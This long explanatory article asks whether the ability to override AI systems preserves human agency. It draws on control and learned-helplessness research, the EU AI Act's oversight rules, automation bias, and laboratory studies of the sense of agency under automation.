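# Does the ability to override AI preserve human agency? Control, helplessness, reliance and complacency

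## What control, agency and helplessness mean when people use AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now score, draft, recommend and act in work that people used to do alone, and most let a person step in. A user can reject an answer, correct it, interrupt the system or switch it off. A company can change how the system will behave in the future. Developers and lawmakers often cite these powers as the reason people remain in charge. Psychologists have studied for decades how having or lacking control affects people, and more recently researchers have examined how people use the controls on automated systems. Both bodies of research are relevant to whether being able to overrule an AI system gives people more influence over what happens or mainly makes them feel better about it.

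A bank might use a model to estimate the chance that a loan applicant will default and to recommend whether to lend. The loan officer can follow or overrule the recommendation, but the applicant cannot. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) analyse this arrangement under United Kingdom law and list four possible outcomes: the officer agrees with a refusal, overturns a refusal, agrees with an approval, or overturns an approval. The applicant gets the loan in two of these cases but doesn't make the decision in either.

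European data protection law gives the loan applicant something weaker than an override. *Agency*, a Rutgers AI Ethics Lab glossary entry still under review, summarises the law as giving people a right, with limited exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. A company that does make such decisions must let the person ask for human intervention, give his view and contest the result. But once a loan officer really makes the decision, it no longer looks solely automated, and the applicant's protection depends on how she uses her override.

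The loan officer has "held control" because the bank's software includes an override button and the bank's rules let her press it. She has perceived control if she believes that pressing it will get the applicant his loan. She exercises control if she presses it on this file, and her control is effective if the applicant then receives money he would not otherwise have received. She can have any of these without the next. Psychologists have long drawn part of this distinction. *A guide to constructs of control* (Skinner, 1996) sorted more than 100 terms by whether they concern objective control, subjective control or experiences of control. For AI systems, it is useful to divide objective control further, because a button can exist and do nothing.

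Effective control has a simple measure, which psychologists call contingency, the difference that an action makes to the probability of an outcome:

contingency = P(loan | override) − P(loan | no override)

Suppose that applicants with a recommended refusal get a loan 5% of the time if the officer leaves the recommendation alone, and 95% of the time if she overrides it. The contingency is 0.90. Now put a credit committee above her that reverses most of her overrides, so that the second figure drops to 15%. The contingency is 0.10, although the button, the rule book and quite possibly her own beliefs have not changed. (The comparison has to be between like files, since an officer presumably overrides for the stronger ones.)

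Langlois, Cramer and Mohagen (2002), in *Isolating the Effects of Control, Choice, and Prediction*, designed an experiment that separated choice from control. Participants expected to do a task for a short or a long time, depending on which envelope they or the experimenter picked. The envelopes held either different times or the same time, and a participant who picked between identical envelopes had a choice but no control. Cramer, Nickels and DeBlock (2023), in *Perceived Control in Multiple Option Scenarios*, later compared degrees of actual control with people's perceptions of it, using almost 500 undergraduates and between two and five options. An officer whose committee reverses every override also has a choice but no control, and she may not know it.

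Effective control also does not guarantee a good result. Sargeant and colleagues worry most about loan officers who refuse an application when the model leans towards approval. An officer who does this may have information that the model lacks, or may be prejudiced. They cite evidence that most "lender overrides" are no better than random or favour people who already have the advantage. The study behind that evidence, by Angelova and colleagues, is about judges who set bail, so its findings may not hold for lenders.

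### Who can override, redirect or retrain

Overriding an AI system means replacing or blocking one of its outputs or actions. The user usually has this power, at her employer's discretion.

Redirecting a system means changing what it is doing now, through an instruction, an interruption or a new goal. There is little to redirect in a credit model, but a coding agent writes and runs software over many steps, so its user can stop it midway or give it a different task. The agent may also pause on its own to show an approval prompt, a request for a person to allow or refuse its next action.

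Retraining a system means changing how it will behave in future, through feedback, settings or changes to the model itself. Developers hold most of this power. Employers tend to control the settings, such as the score below which the bank refuses a loan. The user may have a thumbs-down button, but the developer decides whether pressing it has any effect. An officer who overrules a bad recommendation can get the same one the next day, whereas one change to the bank's threshold alters thousands of decisions that she will never see.

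The European Union's AI Act divides these powers in a similar way. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider of a high-risk system (roughly, its developer) to build in measures for human oversight, or to identify measures for the deployer (here, the bank) to put in place. Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to intervene in the system or halt it with a "stop" button or similar control. These powers cover overriding and some redirecting, but not retraining.

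A system can also adjust to the person using it. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (2023) describes a loan manager who is unjustifiably lenient to applicants of his own racial group. An algorithm learns this from his past decisions and recommends lower credit scores for that group to offset the leniency. The manager keeps all his formal powers, including the power to reject any score. But if he goes on as before, the bank's decisions will be closer to what the algorithm's designers wanted. In this example the result is probably fairer, but the manager has less effective control than he thinks.

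### Feeling, belief and capacity

The psychological vocabulary is easy to muddle, because several of its terms sound like synonyms for "being in charge".

The sense of agency is the experience of causing one's actions and, through them, events in the world. Bucknoff's *Motivator and moralizer* treats it as a passing feeling, distinct from autonomy and self-efficacy. The officer may have it as she presses the button and lose it a minute later. A person can also have this feeling without having human agency, which the Rutgers AI Ethics Lab defines as a capacity to turn one's own choices into action with real effect. In the lab's account, that capacity depends on decision rights, usable controls, explanations and routes of appeal.

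Self-efficacy, a concept from Albert Bandura, is the belief that one can carry out the behaviour an outcome requires. Haidt and Rodin (1999), in *Control and Efficacy as Interdisciplinary Bridges*, explain that he distinguished it from the belief that the outcome depends on one's behaviour at all. A veteran loan officer can be sure that she reads a credit file better than the model does and equally sure that the committee will reverse her. Her new colleague trusts the committee to back him but doubts his own judgment. Both may choose not to override the model, for opposite reasons, and training would help only him. Perceived control requires both beliefs, which the encyclopedia entry *Control, Perceived* calls competence and contingency.

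*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) defines autonomy, a broader concept, as the ability to decide and act according to values that are significantly one's own. The competence condition requires that a person can plan, remember and control herself. The authenticity condition requires that the values motivating her are her own, free of distortion or illegitimate outside influence. The officer who has come to care about whatever the model scores highly, without ever deciding to, fails the authenticity condition even if every click is voluntary.

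Psychological empowerment is a motivational state that management researchers measure by questionnaire. Spreitzer's *Empowerment* describes four parts. Meaning is the fit between a job and a person's own values. The loan officer, for example, cares whether creditworthy people get loans. Competence is self-efficacy, or belief in one's ability to do the job, such as her trust in her own reading of a file. Self-determination is a sense of choice over how she works, including whether she follows the model. Impact is the degree to which she can influence results at work, and *Empowered to Lead* (Spreitzer, DeJanasz and Quinn, 1997) calls it the converse of learned helplessness. Learned helplessness is passivity that follows outcomes one could not influence and persists even when one can. Psychologists first saw it in dogs after inescapable electric shocks.

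By that definition, the applicant is not helpless merely because he has no override, though he does lack control. He might pay down a debt, apply again and get the loan, which would be effective control without an override. The officer could be helpless if two years of reversals taught her to stop overriding and she still does not override after the bank abolishes the committee. *Self-efficacy mechanism in human agency* (Bandura, 1982) makes the same point about groups, that people who are convinced they are ineffective stop trying even when they could bring about change together.

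Adding an override to the loan officer's screen most directly affects her self-determination. Whether it also increases her impact depends on whether her overrides stand. *Psychological Empowerment as a Multidimensional Construct*, a test of Spreitzer's scale on 160 nurses, supported the four parts and indicated that self-determination is a precursor of impact, a result that held in part of the same sample a year later. The finding fits the loan officer's case, but greater self-determination doesn't guarantee her more impact. She may feel more competent as she catches the model's mistakes, or less competent each time it turns out to be right.

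Spreitzer's questionnaire measures people's beliefs, including beliefs about their impact, so such scores alone don't show that people are in charge. Spreitzer notes that some employees have felt disempowered despite having power, information and rewards, while others have felt and acted empowered in workplaces with none of the objective features of empowerment. Seibert, Silver and Randolph (2004), in *Taking Empowerment to the Next Level*, likewise found that a work unit's empowerment climate is empirically distinct from its members' psychological empowerment. A bank could therefore install an override and see its officers' scores rise without any change in its loan decisions.

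There is some evidence that people who feel empowered behave more actively. Spreitzer and colleagues surveyed 393 mid-level supervisors at one large American company and asked their subordinates to rate them. Supervisors with higher empowerment scores came across as more innovative, more inspiring and more ready to influence their own bosses. This is a correlation from a single firm, with a sample about 93% male, and it cannot show whether the feeling of empowerment or the behavior came first. A high score on one part of empowerment also does not make up for a low score on another, at least not for every purpose. Spreitzer reports in *A Dimensional Analysis of the Relationship between Psychological Empowerment and Effectiveness* that different parts go with different outcomes and that no single part predicts effectiveness, satisfaction and strain together.

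Less control over a task can mean more autonomy. Buijsman and colleagues argue that people often give up autonomy in one task to better pursue higher-level goals. Their example is a programmer who loses some ability to write code unaided but produces better code with an AI assistant. The officer who no longer works out debt ratios by hand has made a similar trade, and it would be odd to call her disempowered when it gives her more time for applicants with unusual histories.

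The argument's proponents acknowledge a limit. They think it is much more problematic to lose autonomy in decision-making, or control over one's values, than to lose it in coding or mental arithmetic. If the officer can no longer tell a sound application from a weak one, she has given up what the time was meant for. They cite a study in which financial professionals reported that, as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers and about how to do the work without it. These are self-reports, but they describe a loss that would leave people without the skill to use an override well.

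### Relying on a system too much, or too little

Reliance means acting on a system's output, and overreliance means acting on it when it is wrong. Automation complacency is monitoring an automated system less than its errors warrant, as when the officer stops opening the files behind the scores. Automation bias is a tendency to accept a system's output automatically. An officer with this bias may open the file and still defer to the score. Article 14 mentions automation bias by name and requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it.

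People can also rely on AI too little. Algorithm aversion is reluctance to use an algorithm even when it outperforms people, especially after seeing it make a mistake. An averse officer often overrides the system, which leaves applicants worse off. We can therefore learn very little from the number of overrides without also knowing how often the system was wrong, and on which files.

### Three views of what an override does

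On the most hopeful view, an override relieves helplessness and keeps people in charge. People become helpless when they learn that nothing they do makes a difference, and a working override lets the officer make a difference on every file. She need not use it often, because knowing that she can is enough to keep the model's output a recommendation rather than a decision. She also has knowledge that the model lacks. Sargeant and colleagues, despite their doubts, accept that an officer can in principle supply missing context where the model has little data on applicants from a certain group. Even the feeling of control has value. Haidt and Rodin cite findings that people live longer and healthier lives when their sense of control grows.

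A more guarded view holds that an override preserves agency only if it works and people can judge when to use it. The second condition is harder to meet. Buijsman and colleagues note that a damaged shovel shows its damage and a radiologist learns to spot a patient who is not holding his breath and pauses the scan, whereas a wrong credit score looks just like a right one. Displaying the model's uncertainty is of limited help, because small changes to an input can make some systems produce badly wrong outputs with high confidence. Without a usable sign of failure, people rely on other cues. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) cites earlier research which found that whether people accept or reject algorithmic advice depends largely on confidence in their own decisions, which may not match whether the algorithm is right about a particular applicant. The emotional benefit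 of control may also be conditional. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Averill (1983) recalls a review in which control sometimes reduced stress, sometimes increased it and sometimes had no effect.

On the harshest view, an override breeds complacency and moves blame onto people without giving them power. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that people are bad at judging algorithmic outputs and at deciding whether and how to override them. It also argues that discretion can add new bias, as when judges in several US jurisdictions overrode recommendations for release and detained the defendants. Better technology may not help. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contends that people trust accurate systems more and so miss more of their failures, which makes more capable systems harder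 to supervise. Yet the officer who signs a decision answers for it because she could have stopped it, even if she had four minutes per file and no say over the model. Warning her about automation bias gives her neither more time nor more say. *Automation bias in the AI Act* similarly criticises the Act for focusing on providers and not adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias.

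These views make different predictions. If a button that does nothing comforts people as much as a real one, then feeling less helpless does not show that anyone is in control. If an override improves people's decisions only once they can see where the system fails, the guarded view is right, and money should go into making failures visible. Supporting the harsh view requires evidence that people check less because they can overrule the system, or that they keep missing errors even with training, clear warnings and enough time. Missed errors alone are not enough, because the guarded view also predicts them.

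## What psychology established about control and helplessness

The hopeful view of overrides draws on psychology experiments on dogs. In the 1960s, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania noticed by accident that most dogs that had received shocks in a harness later failed to escape shocks in a box, although they only had to jump a barrier. The dogs had been unable to stop the earlier shocks, but they had also just received 64 of them, and either fact could explain their passivity.

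Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, separated the two explanations with three groups of eight dogs. In a harness, dogs in the escape group could end each shock by pressing a panel with their heads. "Yoked" dogs had the same panels, but pressing them did nothing, and each shock lasted as long as the escape group's average for that trial. (Later accounts wrongly pair each yoked dog with a particular escape-group dog.) The third group had no shocks in the harness. A day after the harness sessions, the shocked dogs had ten trials in the box, where jumping the barrier ended the shock. The unshocked dogs had the same trials.

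| Group | Shocks in the harness | Did pressing the panel end them? | Average failures to escape in the box, out of 10 | Dogs that failed 9 or 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escape | 64 | Yes | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
| Yoked | 64 | No | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |
| No shock | 0 | No shocks to end | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |

The escape dogs did about as well as dogs that had never been shocked in the harness, so the shocks alone can't explain why the yoked dogs failed. The escape and yoked dogs differed only in whether pressing the panel stopped the shock. Seligman and Maier inferred that the yoked dogs had learned that nothing they did affected the shock, and that they expected the same in the box, which gave them less reason to try. This expectation also seemed to stop them from learning from success, since yoked dogs occasionally jumped and escaped the shock, then sat through the next one.

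It is unclear how long the effect lasts. A week later, five of the six worst-affected dogs still failed every trial. But in earlier work the effect disappeared if 48 hours passed between the harness and the box, so failing in the box may have helped prolong it.

In a second experiment, nine dogs learned to escape shocks in the box before they went into the harness for shocks they could not stop. Back in the box, they escaped normally. Seligman and Maier then tested nine more dogs whose first shocks in the box were also inescapable, and those dogs later did as badly as dogs with no earlier experience of the box. Learning to escape, rather than familiarity with the box, had protected the first nine. The dogs that had learned to escape also pressed the useless panels in the harness more often than inexperienced dogs did.

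Dogs that were already helpless could recover. In *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog*, Seligman, Maier and Geer (1968) repeatedly forced such dogs to make the movement that ended the shock, and this reduced their failures to escape.

### People ask why they failed

Hiroto (1974), in *Locus of Control and Learned Helplessness*, ran a human version with 96 psychology students and a loud tone. Two of the three groups heard a recorded instruction that "there is something you can do to stop it". Both had a button, but it stopped the tone for only one group. The third group skipped this stage. All the students then used a different device, which stopped the tone when they slid a knob to the correct side. Students whose button had not worked failed to stop the tone on more than half of the trials, compared with 13% for those whose button had worked and 11% for those who had skipped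 the first stage.

Seligman and Maier had matched the groups' exposure to the shocks, but Hiroto did not match exposure to the noise. Students with the dead button heard five seconds of tone per trial, while the others heard 1.4 seconds on average. The two groups rated the tone as about equally unpleasant, which makes extra stress a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

He also told half the students that stopping the tone depended on their skill, and the other half that it was a guessing game. The knob worked the same way for everyone, but students who were told it took skill moved it in time to prevent the tone altogether on an average of 6.1 of 18 trials, compared with 3.2 for those who were told it was guessing.

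Helplessness also carried over between different tasks. Hiroto and Seligman (1975) found that people who had faced insoluble problems were worse at stopping noise afterwards, and that people who had faced inescapable noise were worse at solving anagrams.

The original theory could not explain how far helplessness would spread, or why some people recovered quickly. Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale (1978), in *Learned Helplessness in Humans*, argued that people who find themselves helpless ask why, and that their answer determines what happens next. In this account, people notice that their actions make no difference to an outcome, explain this to themselves, come to expect more of the same, and only then become passive.

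The explanation can vary in three ways. Someone whose corrections to an AI writing assistant keep failing might think she is bad at giving instructions (internal) or that the correction feature fails for everybody (external). She might expect the cause to last (stable) or to go away with the next update (unstable). She might think it affects all software (global) or only this feature (specific). According to the 1978 theory, internal explanations lower self-esteem, stable ones prolong the helplessness, and global ones spread it to other situations. A later experiment gave 96 people the same unsolvable puzzles but different reasons for their failure. Those given a global reason later solved fewer anagrams than those given a specific one.

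Abramson and colleagues also distinguished universal helplessness, in which a person believes that nobody could change the outcome, from personal helplessness, in which he believes that others could but he cannot. Their example of universal helplessness is a father who concludes that nothing he or anyone else does will cure his child's leukemia. Their example of personal helplessness is a student who studies endlessly, fails anyway and decides he is stupid. The father may be right, in which case giving up is not a mistake.

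### Passivity as the default

Almost fifty years after the dog experiments, Maier and Seligman (2016) reversed their theory in *Learned Helplessness at Fifty*. They concluded that passivity is an animal's default, unlearned reaction to prolonged bad events, and that animals overcome it by learning that they have control. The results in the table fit both versions, because the yoked dogs may have learned that their panels were useless, or the escape dogs may have learned that theirs worked.

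The evidence for the revision comes mostly from research on rat brains, which *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) reviews. Prolonged shock strongly activates serotonin cells in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small structure in the brainstem, and this activity produces the passivity and fear. If a rat can end the shocks by turning a wheel, circuits in its prefrontal cortex detect that control and reduce the brainstem's response.

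When researchers silenced the prefrontal region, rats still learned to turn the wheel and end the shocks, but afterwards they were as impaired as rats that had no control. When researchers activated the region in rats that could not end the shocks, those rats later escaped normally. Having control was neither sufficient nor necessary for protection, which depended on the brain responding as though the rat had control. This weakens any argument that people are in charge because they feel better, although outside a laboratory the brain presumably detects control usually because the person has some.

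Control does not protect every animal or prevent every reaction to shock. Female rats turned the wheel as well as males did, but control did not protect them. They appeared to learn the movement as a habit, without tracking whether it ended the shock. When researchers used a drug to shift them away from habit learning, control began to protect them too. Even in males, control left some reactions unchanged, including the release of stress hormones and a reduced preference for sugar water. A 2021 commentary, *Is Learned Helplessness Learned*, questions whether the evidence is enough to abandon the original theory.

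Some human evidence fits the revision. In *The Protective Effects of Perceived Control During Repeated Exposure to Aversive Stimuli*, a brain-imaging study, participants tried less often to avoid an unpleasant sound as uncontrollable trials went on, then avoided it more again in a new setting where they had control. Tafet and Ortiz Alonso (2025) hypothesize in *Learned helplessness and learned controllability* that therapists could treat depression by teaching people to expect control.

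### Can people tell whether they have control?

Both versions of the theory assume that an animal or a person can detect contingency, or P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action).

Suppose an app recommends videos and lets the user mark topics she doesn't want. A topic disappears 60% of the time when she marks it and 50% of the time when she doesn't, because the app drops many topics anyway. The contingency is 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10. To her, marking a topic seems to work more often than not, but only about 10 of every 100 topics she marks disappear because she marked them.

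She can't discover this by marking every topic she dislikes, since she then sees only the first probability. To compare the two probabilities, she would have to leave some unwanted topics unmarked. Even then, she would need nearly 400 topics of each kind for an 80% chance of statistically distinguishing 60% from 50%, and hardly anybody will do this.

Suppose another app drops 20% of the topics she marks and never drops a topic she hasn't marked. The contingency is 0.20, twice as high, although the button fails four times out of five. She would probably prefer the first app. The contingency can also be negative. Suppose an app treats marking a topic as a sign of interest, so marked topics disappear 40% of the time and unmarked ones 50%. She influences this app, but she would do better not to use the button.

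Experiments give some reason to expect people to misjudge how much control they have. In one, people pressed buttons to try to control which of two lights came on, "Score" or "No Score". Their judgments of their control rose with the number of successes and were unrelated to how much control they actually had. Training them on selected examples did not make them more accurate. However, when Alloy and Abramson (1979) gave people between 0% and 75% control over a light, those with more control perceived that they had more.

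Ellen Langer's *The Illusion of Control* (1975) is the best-known evidence that people can feel control over pure chance. In one of her experiments, office workers bought one-dollar lottery tickets. Some chose their own ticket and others took the one they were given. When a seller later offered to buy the tickets back, those who had chosen asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96. The difference shows how much a choice can matter to people even when it has no effect on the result. The price isn't a pure measure of perceived control, though, because the workers may have had other reasons to value a ticket they had picked, such as the regret they would feel if they sold it and it won.

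### The stop button and the nursing home

A feeling of control might still be good for people. Singer and Glass, in *Making Your World More Livable*, describe an experiment in which two groups worked through noise, and one group had a button to stop it if it bothered them too much. Most of that group never pressed the button, so they heard the same noise as the other group. Afterwards, people without the button made errors in reading and arithmetic, tolerated little frustration and were unwilling to do favours. People with the button showed almost none of these effects.

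This is the most encouraging result for anyone designing an override, because people did not have to use the control to benefit from it. Singer and Glass say that giving people the possibility of control, even if they never use it, may be the most effective way to limit the consequences of stress. Their account is written for a general audience and gives no figures, so the size of the effect is hard to judge from it. Glass, Singer and Pennebaker acknowledge in *Behavioral and Physiological Effects of Uncontrollable Environmental Events* that the demonstrated after-effects were mainly drops in performance soon after the noise.

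It is also unclear whether control itself produced the benefit. A person with a stop button knows that the noise can't become worse than she is willing to bear, and Singer and Glass report that predictable noise also does less harm. Some of the benefit might therefore come from knowing what to expect, in which case a predictable system with no override could provide it too.

Outside the laboratory, *Human response to environmental noise* surveyed 1,015 people and found that perceived control over aircraft noise predicted some of its effects better than the noise level did. The survey did not manipulate perceived control, however, so people may have reported more control because the noise bothered them less.

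*The Effects of Choice and Enhanced Personal Responsibility for the Aged* (Langer and Rodin, 1976), the most famous study of the benefits of control, involved 91 residents on two floors of a Connecticut nursing home. On one floor, the administrator told residents that they were responsible for their own lives. They could choose a houseplant to look after and an evening to watch a film. On the other floor, he stressed that the staff were responsible for them. The staff gave these residents a plant, watered it for them, and assigned their film night. Three weeks later, by the study's measures, 93% of the first group had improved overall, compared with 21% of the second. Eighteen months later, 7 of 47 residents (15%) in the first group had died, compared with 13 of 44 (30%) in the second.

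The difference in death rates made the study famous, but it is the study's weakest result. It was originally reported as clearly statistically significant because of a calculation error, and after a published correction it fell short of the usual threshold. A simple test on the raw counts gives a probability of about 0.09 that a difference at least this large would arise by chance. If three of the deaths had happened on the other floor, the rates would have been 21% and 23%.

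Even that test overstates the strength of the evidence, because it treats the 91 residents as independent cases. Langer and Rodin assigned whole floors to the two conditions, so the study compares one floor with another, and differences in staff, friendships or illness between the floors could have affected everyone on them. The treatment also combined several things. Residents on one floor had more choices, a living thing to care for and an encouraging speech, while residents on the other heard that other people would take care of them, which may itself have harmed them. The study is suggestive about responsibility in general, but it shows very little about the effect of any one choice.

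### What this predicts for an AI override

The noise experiment suggests that an AI override may help people who never use it, if they find the system's errors stressful and believe that the override works. It should improve their mood and their later work, but not the system's results, because nobody has changed them.

If a loan officer uses her override and it doesn't work, she may be less likely to use a working one later. Hiroto's students were told that they could stop the tone, found that they could not, and then often failed to stop it with a knob that worked. We can't tell from his experiment whether a fake control is worse than none, because no group heard the same tone knowing from the start that it could not be stopped. The 1978 theory predicts that whether the officer recovers depends on what she blames. An officer who blames one obstructive credit committee should start overriding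 again once the bank abolishes it, but one who has decided that she is a poor judge of applicants, or that banks never listen, may remain passive in her next job.

Early success with overrides should matter, especially if the 2016 revision is right. Sparing people failed overrides may be enough if helplessness has to be learned, but if passivity is the default under prolonged stress, people need positive experience of control. A bank could provide it by having new loan officers overrule a bad recommendation in their first week and see the applicant get the loan. Officers who had already given up would probably need more than an email announcing that overrides now counted. The helpless dogs often learned nothing from a single lucky escape, and experimenters had to guide them through the working response repeatedly.

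Early success could also mislead people. The dogs that had first learned to escape pressed panels that had no effect more than the other dogs did, and a user whose first corrections worked may keep making them long after an update has disconnected the button. Some software also contains placebo controls that never did anything, and she would be slow to notice that they don't work.

### What does not carry over from shocks and noise

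In these experiments, ending the shock or the noise was always the right thing to do, whereas overruling an AI system may be a mistake. Helplessness theory predicts whether people will try to change an outcome, but it gives almost no basis for judging whether they should.

Feedback is also far slower with most software. A dog that pressed a working panel felt the shock end at once. A loan officer who overturns a refusal may wait years to learn whether the borrower repays, and she never learns whether the applicants she turned down would have repaid. If control protects people only when they detect it, as the rat research suggests, an override that works but gives slow or no feedback might protect them very little.

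Most AI output is neither painful nor prolonged, and many users can close the window. The laboratory effects were often brief. The animals' failure to escape, for example, lasted two or three days. In some surveys, students say that AI makes them feel helpless, but feeling helpless is different from failing to act when action would work.

The largest difference is that the yoked dogs stopped pressing after their efforts had failed, whereas many people stop checking an AI system because it has been right for weeks. In either case, a log of the officer's decisions would contain no overrides. Showing her that the override works could help if she has given up, but it gives her no reason to start checking if she is satisfied with the model.

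## Laboratory measurements of the sense of agency under automation

People who have stopped overruling an AI system may or may not still feel that the results are their own doing. Psychologists have measured this feeling, called the sense of agency, while computers took over more and more of a task. In some of these experiments people kept the final say, either because the computer could not act until they pressed a button or because they could rewrite its draft before sending it.

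### Ratings and intentional binding

The simplest method is to ask participants after a trial to rate how much control they felt, or how far they caused the result. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Sense of Agency* points out that this can be a bizarre question when nobody else could have caused the result. Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019), in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, warn that participants who notice an experiment has several conditions tend to rate them differently even if they felt the same in all of them. This is a concern in automation experiments because participants can easily tell when the computer has started making the decisions.

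Intentional binding is a less direct measure. People tend to perceive the interval between a deliberate action and its effect as shorter than it was. In the original method, a participant watches a clock hand that goes round once every 2.56 seconds. In one block of trials, she presses a key and reports where the hand was when she pressed it. In another, she hears a tone at a random time and reports when it sounded. These two blocks measure how she times each event by itself. In the other two blocks, her key press produces a tone a quarter of a second later, and she reports the time of the press in one block and of the tone in the other.

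Suppose she now places the press 15 milliseconds later than before, and the tone 45 milliseconds earlier. The perceived interval has shrunk by 15 + 45 = 60 milliseconds, and researchers take this as a sign that she felt she caused the tone. Many experiments skip the clock and have people estimate the interval directly. This is quicker, but it can't show whether the perceived time of the action or of the effect shifted. The measure is also noisy, so it takes many trials to compare two conditions.

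Binding attracted researchers because early experiments found that it disappears when the movement is involuntary. Later results have made it less clear what binding measures. Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner*, cite studies that found binding in chains of cause and effect without any intentional action, and one that found similar binding for voluntary and involuntary movements (another study contradicts it). If causation is enough to produce binding, it may show only that a person has registered that the button works. Defenders of the measure reply that it can still measure agency if researchers compare each condition with a control in which the same events happen without a deliberate act.

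Binding and ratings also conflict fairly often. Ma, Hommel and Chen (2019) found in *Context-induced contrast and assimilation effects in explicit and implicit measures of agency* that removing a short break between two experimental phases reversed the effect of earlier experience on ratings but not on binding. They concluded that the two measures rely on different sources of information.

Binding and ratings can disagree sharply when the partner is a machine. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, a review, describes an experiment by Obhi and Hall in which a participant and a hidden partner both pressed keys to cause a tone, and the participant then learned which of them had caused it. Binding occurred with a human partner regardless of who had caused the tone, but not with a computer partner, even on trials where participants knew they had caused it themselves. *Intentional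 binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* also reports that binding reflects the sense of agency in pairs of people but not in human-computer pairs. Ratings therefore deserve more weight than binding in studies of automated systems, although ratings have problems too.

### Who chooses the heading, and who presses the button

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, had 13 people at a French aerospace laboratory, none with particular expertise in flying, supervise a simulated aircraft. On each trial another aircraft appeared on the flight path, and the software marked it with a red circle. Avoiding it took three steps: choosing a new heading, entering it with a scroll wheel, and pressing a button to engage it. After a delay of 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds, a message showed whether the manoeuvre had resolved the conflict.

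Participants estimated that delay on a scale from 0 to 3 seconds. They did nine trials at each of four levels of automation. After each set of nine, they also rated, from 0 to 3, how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

| Level of automation | What the computer did after spotting the conflict | What the participant did | Estimated delay | Rating of own causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
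| Lowest | Nothing | Chose the heading, entered it, pressed the button | Shortest | Highest |
| Second | Chose the heading | Entered it, pressed the button | Second shortest | Second highest |
| Third | Chose the heading and entered it | Pressed the button | Second longest | Second lowest |
| Full | Did everything | Watched | Longest | Lowest |

Both measures changed in the predicted direction at every step, and every step was statistically significant.

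The third level is the most relevant to AI overrides. The command took effect only when the participant pressed the button, so the aircraft's turn depended on her as much as when she did everything herself, but she still felt less responsible for it. People who pressed the button gave higher ratings than people who only watched. However, pressing the button did not restore the sense of agency they had lost when the computer took over choosing the heading and operating the scroll wheel.

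The veto was also a poor one. Refusing to press would presumably have left the two aircraft in conflict, and Berberian and colleagues describe no way for the participant to enter her own heading at that level. A pilot who could replace the computer's heading with a better one might feel more in charge.

The experiment was small, and each participant gave only one rating per level. Automation made no significant difference to the estimates at the shortest delay. In the fully automatic condition, the interval began with a light and a sound instead of a key press, so this condition differed from the others in more than its level of automation. Participants' ratings and time estimates correlated strongly (−0.84 on average), which Berberian and colleagues treat as support for binding. But each person's correlation rests on only four pairs of values, and any two measures that both change steadily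 with automation will correlate strongly. The experiment did not test whether people who felt more in control flew better, a question Berberian and colleagues left to future work.

### Telling a computer what to do

In the aircraft task, people who chose the heading also entered it themselves. With much software now, a person instead states what she wants and the computer does it. In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) tested this arrangement in two online experiments.

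In the second, more realistic one, a ghost moved left or right on the screen and won or lost 10 points. In the "specific" condition, the participant pressed the left or right arrow key, a synthetic voice repeated the direction, and the ghost moved that way. In the "general" condition, the participant pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random. Participants estimated either the interval between their key press and the voice or the interval between the voice and the ghost's movement. After every 18 trials, they rated how much they had caused the ghost's movement, from 0 to 4. The analysis covered 47 people.

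Those who had picked the direction with an arrow key mostly said that they had caused the movement, and those who had pressed the space bar mostly said that they had not. The ratings accurately reflected whether the participant's choice determined the direction, since pressing the space bar made the ghost move but did not influence where it went. Winning doesn't explain the difference, because people gave low ratings after pressing the space bar even when the ghost happened to win them points. Carrying out the action doesn't explain it either, because the computer moved the ghost in both conditions.

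The time estimates followed a different pattern. The interval between the key press and the voice seemed short, but the interval between the voice and the movement did not, whether or not people had chosen the direction. Didion and colleagues conclude that people instinctively feel agency over the computer's response to a command but not over the final outcome. They recommend that designers who want users to take responsibility should slow them down and make them reflect, because users will not take responsibility by instinct.

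That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the measurements. The second interval ran from the computer's voice to the ghost's movement, and neither event was the participant's own action. Participants did not estimate the whole interval from key press to movement, which would show whether they felt they had moved the ghost. The analysis also used residuals, the errors left after a regression removed the effect of the interval's length. Residuals average about zero across all the trials, so if one interval comes out below zero, the other will tend to come out above it. The measurements do establish that the first interval seemed shorter relative to the second.

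For control by command, the ratings are therefore the more useful result. People can feel responsible for what a machine does on their behalf if their instructions determine what it does. Telling a coding agent exactly which function to change is like pressing an arrow key, while telling it to "make this better" is closer to pressing the space bar, although the user may still judge the result by her own standards. Didion and colleagues do not claim that their findings extend to tasks with serious consequences.

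Didion and colleagues describe an experiment by Coyle and colleagues in which a low level of computer assistance left people's sense of agency intact. A high level reduced it, even though the assistance helped them achieve their goals.

### A partner that might step in

Many AI systems share a task with a person, and either can act. Le and colleagues studied a very simple version of this arrangement with a virtual partner called Bobby, shown as a smiling face on the screen. A circle grew, and participants had to press a key to stop it before it turned red. They lost fewer points the longer they waited, but lost the most if nobody stopped it. Participants worked alone in one condition, were told that Bobby could also stop the circle in another, and watched the circle stop by itself in a third. Bobby was programmed to act on 30% of trials, and only once the circle was close to full size.

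Participants rated their control from 1 to 100. A tone also sounded when the circle stopped, and participants held down the space bar for as long as they thought had passed between the tone and the circle's change of colour. Le and colleagues divided this estimate by the true interval, so a lower figure means stronger binding. They discarded trials in which participants had not acted. They analysed data from 123 people in the first experiment and 102 in the second, which added a condition in which Bobby watched but could not act.

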